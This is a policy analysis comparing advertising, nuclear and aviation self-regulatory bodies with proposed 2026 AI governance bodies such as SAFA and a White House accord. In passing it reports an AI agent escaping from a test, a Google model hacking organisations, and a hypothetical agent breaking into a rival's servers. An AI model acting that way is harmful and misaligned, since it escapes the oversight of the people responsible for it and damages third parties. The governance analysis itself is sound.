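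OpenAI could have taken its dispute with Anthropic to NAD in February 2026, when Sam Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "clearly dishonest" in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). Companies in other industries have challenged rivals' Super Bowl commercials there, according to BBB National Programs' *Big Game Ad Claims* (2024). There is no public record that OpenAI did. Altman could reach a huge audience within minutes, whereas even a fast-track decision would have come weeks after the game. When a company can answer a rival publicly for free, a panel has to offer something more, such as a finding that people will believe because it comes from neither side.

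NAD could probably hear some safety disputes already. Its definition of advertising includes promotional claims on a company's website, so a developer could challenge a rival for selling its model as "the safest" or as resistant to jailbreaks. NAD has also handled technical evidence about AI. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) describes a competitor's challenge to Starkey, a maker of AI hearing aids, which had used an AI tool to test its product. NAD told Starkey that companies must validate such tools for the particular claims they make, and Starkey agreed to change its advertising. But NAD judges only what a company tells its customers, so it could not investigate how an agent escaped from a test or recommend that a developer postpone a release.

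A case at NAD doesn't protect a company from the courts either. Apple had advertised AI features as "available now" before they were, and NAD objected. Apple also faced eight class actions on the same issue, and Mondaq's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have To Be True* reports that in May 2026 the plaintiffs asked a judge to approve a $250 million settlement.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

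US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step, because the companies oversee INPO but gave it the authority to press any of them to change. They did so because they realised that one company's actions affected them all. Another serious accident might have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

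The companies also had a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must contribute. Devanney, an outspoken critic of the nuclear regulator, writes that this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other". AI developers have only part of this incentive. A disaster at one could bring new restrictions on them all, but none has to help pay for a rival's accident.

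INPO sends teams of experienced operators, some borrowed from other companies, to inspect each plant against standards that the industry helped to write, and gives the plant a confidential rating. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how chief executives learned each other's ratings at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant had done badly had to face other executives whose companies might have to pay if it had an accident.

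INPO's admirers think this private pressure is the main reason it works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits top executives' participation and tough but private reviews, and plays down federal authority, penalties and public embarrassment. According to the article, US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. But running time measures reliability better than safety, and stricter regulation, better equipment and new owners may also have contributed to the increase.

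The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding", according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sharply criticised the company's senior management, and the company's president and chief executive both left in 1988.

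Rees treats Peach Bottom as a sign that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC. This seems right, because INPO had diagnosed the problem years earlier but could not get the company to fix it. INPO may still have achieved something the NRC could not have done alone. The NRC could close the plant, but criticism from the rest of the industry made it much harder for the company's leaders to blame an overzealous government.

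The need for insurance may also keep plants in INPO. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative names the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, among the organisations that work with INPO to improve performance. This fits Devanney's claim but doesn't confirm that insurers insist on membership. If they do, leaving INPO could force a plant to close, so membership is only formally voluntary.

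Even a peer reviewer and a regulator together can miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio unexpectedly found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, where acid had eaten through the steel. The plant's owner belonged to INPO, and according to a document on the NRC's website, the plant had just received the best possible rating on all 17 of the regulator's performance indicators.

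### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is the least like a dispute panel, because it hears no complaints and assigns no blame. It was formed in response to a White House commission, which called in 1997 for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions sit on it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. They study accidents and near misses for recurring causes and agree on measures to address them.

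CAST at first relied mainly on reports of past crashes, but as crashes became rarer, it turned to data from ordinary flights. Airlines now contribute recordings from their aircraft and confidential reports from their staff to a shared programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details and combines the data. An airline can see how its record compares with the average but can't look up a competitor's. A crew that lands too fast at a difficult airport may think it made an isolated mistake, but the combined data can show that crews from many airlines make the same one.

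Airlines and pilots share this information because the law limits how the FAA can use it. The FAA generally can't use an airline's voluntary flight data or a pilot's honest report to punish that airline or pilot, unless the conduct was criminal or deliberate. It runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold them accountable.

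Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. AI developers may be less willing to report losing control of an agent, because that is much more embarrassing than a wildlife collision.

CAST decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a measure it considers unworkable. This probably weakens some measures, but it also means that the airlines' own experts have accepted the reasons for new equipment or training before CAST recommends it. Airlines then adopt the measures voluntarily, though the FAA can make a measure mandatory for everyone.

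### Whether CAST made flying safer

The FAA has reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work, but also new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and their effects are hard to separate. For example, one of CAST's first measures was a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made that device compulsory in 2000, so both CAST and the regulator could claim credit for any crash it prevented after that.

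Suppose that the risk started at 100 and would have fallen to 40 without CAST, thanks to better aircraft and stricter rules. It actually fell to 17, so CAST would have removed 23 of the 83 points, or a little over a quarter. That would still be a great achievement, since it would have more than halved the remaining risk. But the 40 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. The US also had several terrible crashes in the mid-1990s, so the record might have improved somewhat even if nobody had done anything.

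People can also fail to act on shared data. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in FAA data covering a little over three years. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on that data. An AI body that collected reports of near misses would need to make someone responsible for following them up.

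AI developers would find it harder to run a body like CAST than airlines do. An AI agent's logs contain far more commercial secrets than a record of a hard landing, and airlines mostly don't compete on safety. A neutral organisation like MITRE could remove the company's name from the logs, but there are so few frontier developers that the others might still guess whose model was involved.

### The features the three bodies share

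The table compares the three bodies on eight features that might explain why companies keep using them. Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and increase if a company persists. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Feature | NAD | INPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Yes | Partly: repeated inspections | Partly: target dates |
| Low cost of entry | Partly: fees depend on revenue | No: members fund it and open their plants | No: members supply staff and data |
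| Backstop | Yes: FTC | Yes: NRC | Yes: FAA |
| Limited-use protection | Partly: no use of decisions in advertising | Partly: confidential ratings | Yes: legal limits on punishment |
| Neutral staff | Yes | Partly: they work with staff from other members | Partly: MITRE handles the data |
| Published responses | Yes | No | No |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes: recommendation, check, referral | Yes: poor rating, peer pressure, appeal to the board | No |
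| Benefits lost on exit | No | Yes: standing with peers, and possibly insurance | Partly: access to pooled data |

The backstop is the only feature fully present in all three bodies. Each body also restricts how people may use what it produces or collects, and gives some of the work to people from outside the companies involved. The other features vary a great deal. For example, CAST has no sanctions, and NAD has no members to expel.

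These bodies differ most over publicity. NAD publishes its findings and the advertisers' responses, while INPO keeps its ratings private. Each approach suits the evidence the body needs. Anyone can see an advertisement, so NAD can start a case without the advertiser's help. INPO and CAST need companies to reveal things outsiders can't see, and the companies would reveal less if they expected it to become public. An AI panel that judged public claims could therefore work much as NAD does. An incident review board would need more of the confidentiality that INPO and CAST offer, at least while it gathered evidence.

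It seems a voluntary body can demand a lot of its members and still keep them. INPO's members pay for the organisation, let outsiders criticise their plants and lend it their staff, yet none of them has left. Heavy demands may even help, because they leave a company with less to gain from joining just to look responsible. The burden probably matters more for a body like NAD, where a company decides each time whether a complaint is worth making.

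### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that any of them could ruin, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight principles that she had found in arrangements that lasted for generations:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
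3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

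The three bodies protect public trust, which, like a fishery, is a shared resource that one careless company can use up for everyone. INPO fits the principles best. It has a clear membership, the members help write its standards, and their own staff do some of the monitoring. NAD settles disputes quickly, and rivals watch each other's advertisements for it, but it has no defined membership, because almost anyone can bring a case against any national advertiser. CAST gives its members a say in every decision and builds a national picture from each airline's own programme, but it doesn't punish anyone.

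NAD, INPO and CAST all work beside an agency that is ready to step in. This backstop goes further than anything on Ostrom's list, where the seventh principle requires only that governments leave users free to run their own arrangements. One explanation is that Ostrom's farmers and fishers lived near each other and depended on the same resource for their living, so they could hardly ignore their neighbours' disapproval. A large company can ignore its rivals' disapproval unless a more powerful body is ready to act.

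Ostrom's list doesn't include limited-use protection either. Farmers on the same canal can often see who is taking too much water, but nobody outside an AI developer can see its training runs, so a joint body has to persuade the developer to disclose them.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared natural resources and found good support for Ostrom's principles. Ostrom was more cautious and declined to call them necessary conditions for success. She examined arrangements that had failed as well as ones that had lasted, an advantage that a comparison of NAD, INPO and CAST lacks.

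### Why three survivors cannot prove cause

Three successful bodies can share a feature by luck. Suppose that half of all voluntary bodies, successful or not, have any given feature, and that the feature doesn't affect whether they survive. The chance that three surviving bodies all have it is then one in eight. Exactly one of the eight features in the table appears in all three bodies, which is the number we would expect by chance.

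Two examples support the backstop's importance better than the count does. At Peach Bottom, the company's leadership changed only after the regulator closed the plant, and NAD reports that companies often return to it after it refers them to the FTC. But Peach Bottom is one case, and NAD is describing its own success.

Companies may have cooperated because they feared new laws, rather than because an existing agency served as a backstop. The FTC, the NRC and the FAA all existed before the voluntary bodies that work beside them, and each of those voluntary bodies began when the public or the government was demanding action. If fear of new laws was the reason, an agency unwilling to make new rules would be a much weaker backstop than the table suggests.

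Bodies that failed may have had the same features as the three that survived. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings and had the backing of regulators and a powerful government customer, yet it lost all its members in a day. A fair test would compare the three survivors with voluntary bodies that companies abandoned, but those are harder to study because many left few records.

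## Would the bodies proposed in 2026 have the features that made others work?

The bodies proposed for AI, as described by December 2026, probably would not have the features that made others work. Advertising, nuclear power and aviation each have a voluntary body backed by a government agency, but the founders of SAFA, the most ambitious new proposal for AI, are going ahead without that backing. None of the proposals sets out a procedure for one developer to bring a complaint against another. The evidence is about the AI industry itself, but nearly all of it concerns plans, and much of what the public knows about SAFA comes from anonymous sources.

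### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in an essay on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), AI companies would fund the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models counted as "frontier" and test them for dangers, working with government laboratories where national security was at stake.

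Companies would submit their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests were shown to work, testing might become mandatory before a model could be distributed in the US. Kahn writes that developers would hand over models at least 30 days before release, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* give the period as up to 30 days. The difference would matter to a company worried about delay, because only "up to" limits the wait.

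The idea had unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration.

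For a while, the body seemed likely to have a strong backstop. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and that would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has no obvious expertise in AI, but Kahn explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them.

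The federal version then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The fullest public account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. 李 also says the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

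The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei's September essay on slowing down. SAFA therefore began as a plan for supervised self-regulation and continued without supervision after the supervisor dropped out.

### What SAFA would do

李 lists four functions for SAFA:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
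- writing standards for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

Clearer promises would make some disputes much easier to judge. A developer that shows its auditor one model out of five can now argue that it has kept its word. If SAFA specified that an audit must cover every model above a certain capability, a panel would have a rule to apply. A reporting standard would also help. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. If a standard allowed 15 days from detection, the only question left would be when OpenAI detected the intrusion.

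But none of the four functions includes investigating an incident or hearing a complaint. The working group has not even decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to run all the tests frontier models need. They want to add more, but the group has not agreed how to divide the work.

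Membership is also undecided. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models will probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The eight large companies in at least one existing arrangement form 28 possible pairs of disputants, and SAFA's three founders form only three of them. Hugging Face would not be a founder either, so SAFA could have heard its complaints about OpenAI only if it accepted cases from outsiders.

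The working group has discussed well-known people as possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Its candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Such prominent outsiders could make SAFA more credible, but Christiano would have to step aside from any case about OpenAI.

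In early October, a news aggregator claimed that SAFA had launched. The claim is probably false, because no company has publicly confirmed a launch and the founders would have every reason to announce one. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but that statement came before the aggregator's claim and doesn't rule out a later launch.

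### How FINRA differs

Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, so membership is effectively compulsory. Member firms must take most of their business disputes with each other to FINRA's arbitrators, and customers can require firms to arbitrate too. The arbitrators' awards are binding, courts can overturn them only on narrow grounds, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay. It can also fine or expel firms.

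Expulsion is a powerful threat because it puts a brokerage firm out of most of its business. SAFA could withhold only its own services, such as access to accredited auditors, and a large developer might manage without those.

The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal would give an AI body similar power. If a developer could not release a new model in the US without passing the tests, and the model would earn $100 million a month there, each month of refusing to comply would cost the developer $100 million, whatever it thought of the body. But only the government could impose such a condition, and SAFA's founders do not have its backing.

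The reported plan for SAFA also leaves out FINRA's role in resolving disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists this among FINRA's main jobs, along with making rules, enforcing them and licensing professionals. The SAFA plan has equivalents for making rules and licensing.

FINRA has legal powers, but its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. This problem would be worse in AI. A fine of $5.7 million would equal about an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

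FINRA has also been slow to use milder sanctions. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding fault, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and several whistleblowers have also complained that FINRA is too lenient.

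### The arguments over self-regulation

The best argument for SAFA is that it could exist soon. Hassabis wanted a body working before the end of 2026, and an industry-funded one could hire scarce experts without waiting for Congress to pay them. It could also start as a voluntary body and become compulsory once people trusted its tests. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks something like it may be the best that is politically possible under the current administration.

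Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the standards. Both conditions are reasonable, but SAFA's founders have publicly met neither. A voluntary body could last for years without becoming compulsory, especially if its existence made legislators feel less need to act.

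Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations compares such bodies to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives, though public governors can develop conflicts too.

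The council suggests that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and that AI companies pay separately for shared testing tools. The same separation would suit a dispute panel. If SAFA's three founders each paid a third of a panel's budget, a founder that left after an unwelcome finding would take a third of the money with it. Having the founders pay into a fund several years ahead would weaken this threat.

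The council raises two further problems that would directly affect a panel. Developers now decide release by release whether to let outsiders test their models, and the testing is done under confidentiality agreements, so a panel would have no guaranteed access to the evidence. Some findings could also reveal dangerous capabilities that the government would want to classify. The panel might then be unable to publish its reasons, which would deprive it of publicity, one of the few forms of pressure a voluntary body has.

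According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg doubts that developers need to coordinate at all, because he thinks they already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. He is partly right, since a company that has an accident can lose customers and face lawsuits. But those incentives did not lead Google to promptly disclose the hacks its model carried out in May 2026.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said, according to 李, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. SAFA's founders all belong to the forum and could have proposed a dispute panel there. They may have preferred a new body because the forum's other members include Meta, whose chief executive opposed the idea.

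### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is further along than SAFA, because its six signatories have agreed on dates for carrying it out. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted questions about enforcement before the White House released the text. According to CNA, the companies and members of the administration's AI task force met on 3 December and set the following dates.

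| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

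The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can hold it in March without breaking its promise. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties for missing any of the dates.

As reported, each of the six companies reviews its own compliance, and no joint panel compares them. If Google's auditor demanded tests of every unreleased model and Meta's auditor did not, both companies could report that they had complied.

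The accord still has some advantages. It includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives opposed the federal body, and it covers 15 of the 28 possible pairs of large companies. The deadlines also make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems fair, but the heft comes from the White House's attention, which could fade.

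Two other texts with similar weaknesses appeared in the same weeks. Signatories of November's Paris call promised, among other things, to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies among them, but not Google or Meta, and says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from several AI companies. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility proportionately for foreseeable harms, which could help a panel divide the blame for an incident. But according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, and the article describes no procedure for applying them to a case.

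### Embedded evaluators and tests by rivals

Amodei's September essay also proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to a developer so that they could verify its safety measures. They could notice a problem months before an ordinary auditor, who might visit once a year. They would also see how a company reached a decision, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its cybersecurity tests in July, while the staff involved still remembered their reasons.

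An embedded evaluator works with one company, however, and cannot hear a dispute between two. Anthropic has pledged to accept such evaluators, but it pays for its own, so they may hesitate to criticise it severely. A joint body could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and sending each company different ones after a year or two.

Musk suggested that competing developers test each other's models before release. The idea is attractive because rivals have both the skill to find dangerous flaws and a strong motive to look for them. In a 2025 trial, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that were already public. Testing before release would give the developer the findings while it could still act on them.

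The motive is also the main weakness, because a rival gains if a competitor's launch slips, and the developer would have good reason to distrust a finding that its model was too dangerous to release. The developer would also have to reveal an unreleased product and probably a launch date to its rivals, which carries antitrust risks. If eight developers each released four models a year and every rival tested every model, they would have to run 224 sets of tests a year. Musk's suggestion would need a neutral body to share out the tests and decide what to do when a developer rejected the results, but as reported it doesn't include one.

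### The SAFE draft

The SAFE guidelines, which a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance was drafting in August, come closest to the aviation safety team, because both rely on confidential reports. SAFE's plan to notify affected parties would also have helped Australia and the organisations that Google's model hacked.

The argument for SAFE is that companies would have to do much less than they would under a dispute panel. Nobody has to accuse a rival, accept blame or delay a product, and a company that reports a mistake may learn that others have already solved it. One objection is that a promise of confidentiality from the Linux Foundation gives companies less protection than the legal limits on punishment under which airlines share data.

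Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not joined the alliance by October, so SAFE might collect incidents from nearly everyone except the developers with the most capable models. It could still be useful if those developers' customers reported what the models did on their systems.

### What would happen to a complaint

Suppose one developer's agent breaks into another developer's servers, and the victim complains that the warning came two months late. The table shows how each arrangement would handle the complaint and, for comparison, how FINRA handles a dispute between two brokers.

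| Arrangement | Who could bring the case | How fast | If the company ignores the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Either broker | No fixed limit for the whole case | Suspension for not paying an award |
| SAFA | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | No limit reported | No penalty in the accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody; evaluators could raise it themselves | Possibly at once | Depends on their contract |
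| Tests by rivals | Nobody; the tests concern models before release | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SAFE draft | Nobody; either company could report the incident | No limit described | No penalty described |

The victim would probably do best to phone the other company, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. If both companies had signed the accord, the victim could also raise the matter at one of the signatories' regular meetings, but the other signatories would have no duty to look into it.

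SAFA's founders could add the features missing from its row of the table on their own. For example, its charter could let any affected company file a complaint against a member, and require that member to reply within 20 business days and publish whether it has followed the finding. The National Advertising Division works similarly, although it asks for far smaller concessions.

### The missing features

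The next table compares the four proposals that are detailed enough to judge against the eight features found in the older voluntary bodies. "Undecided" means the planners have not publicly settled the point. Some of the other entries are judgements based on press reports.

| Feature | SAFA | White House accord | Embedded evaluators | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Undecided | Partly: for setting up controls | No | None described |
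| Low cost of entry | Undecided | Partly: each company pays for a team and an auditor | No: permanent staff are expensive | Probably |
| Backstop | No | Partly: the FTC might punish broken promises | No | None described |
| Limited-use protection | Undecided | None reported | Undecided | Partly: confidential reports |
| Neutral staff | Probably | Partly: the company hires the auditor | Partly: the company pays | Partly: a neutral host |
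| Published responses | Undecided | None reported | Undecided | Partly: recommendations only |
| Graduated sanctions | Undecided | No | No | None described |
| Benefits lost on exit | Undecided | No | No | None described |

Six of SAFA's eight entries are undecided, so it could still succeed or fail. Its founders can choose most of these features, but they can't create a government backstop or full legal protection for what companies disclose.

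The FTC might provide a weak backstop if members publicly promised to answer complaints and follow SAFA's procedures. But its chairman is suspicious of the large developers' motives, so he may not want to lend his authority to a body they run.

California could provide a stronger one. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he had also recently signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models.

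The recommendations partly conflict with SAFA because they say the state, not the companies, should write the baseline standards. But SAFA could hear disputes about how to apply those standards, and a developer would take its findings more seriously if a state regulator might read them later. The recommendations are not yet law, so SAFA may open before anyone knows whether California will have these powers.
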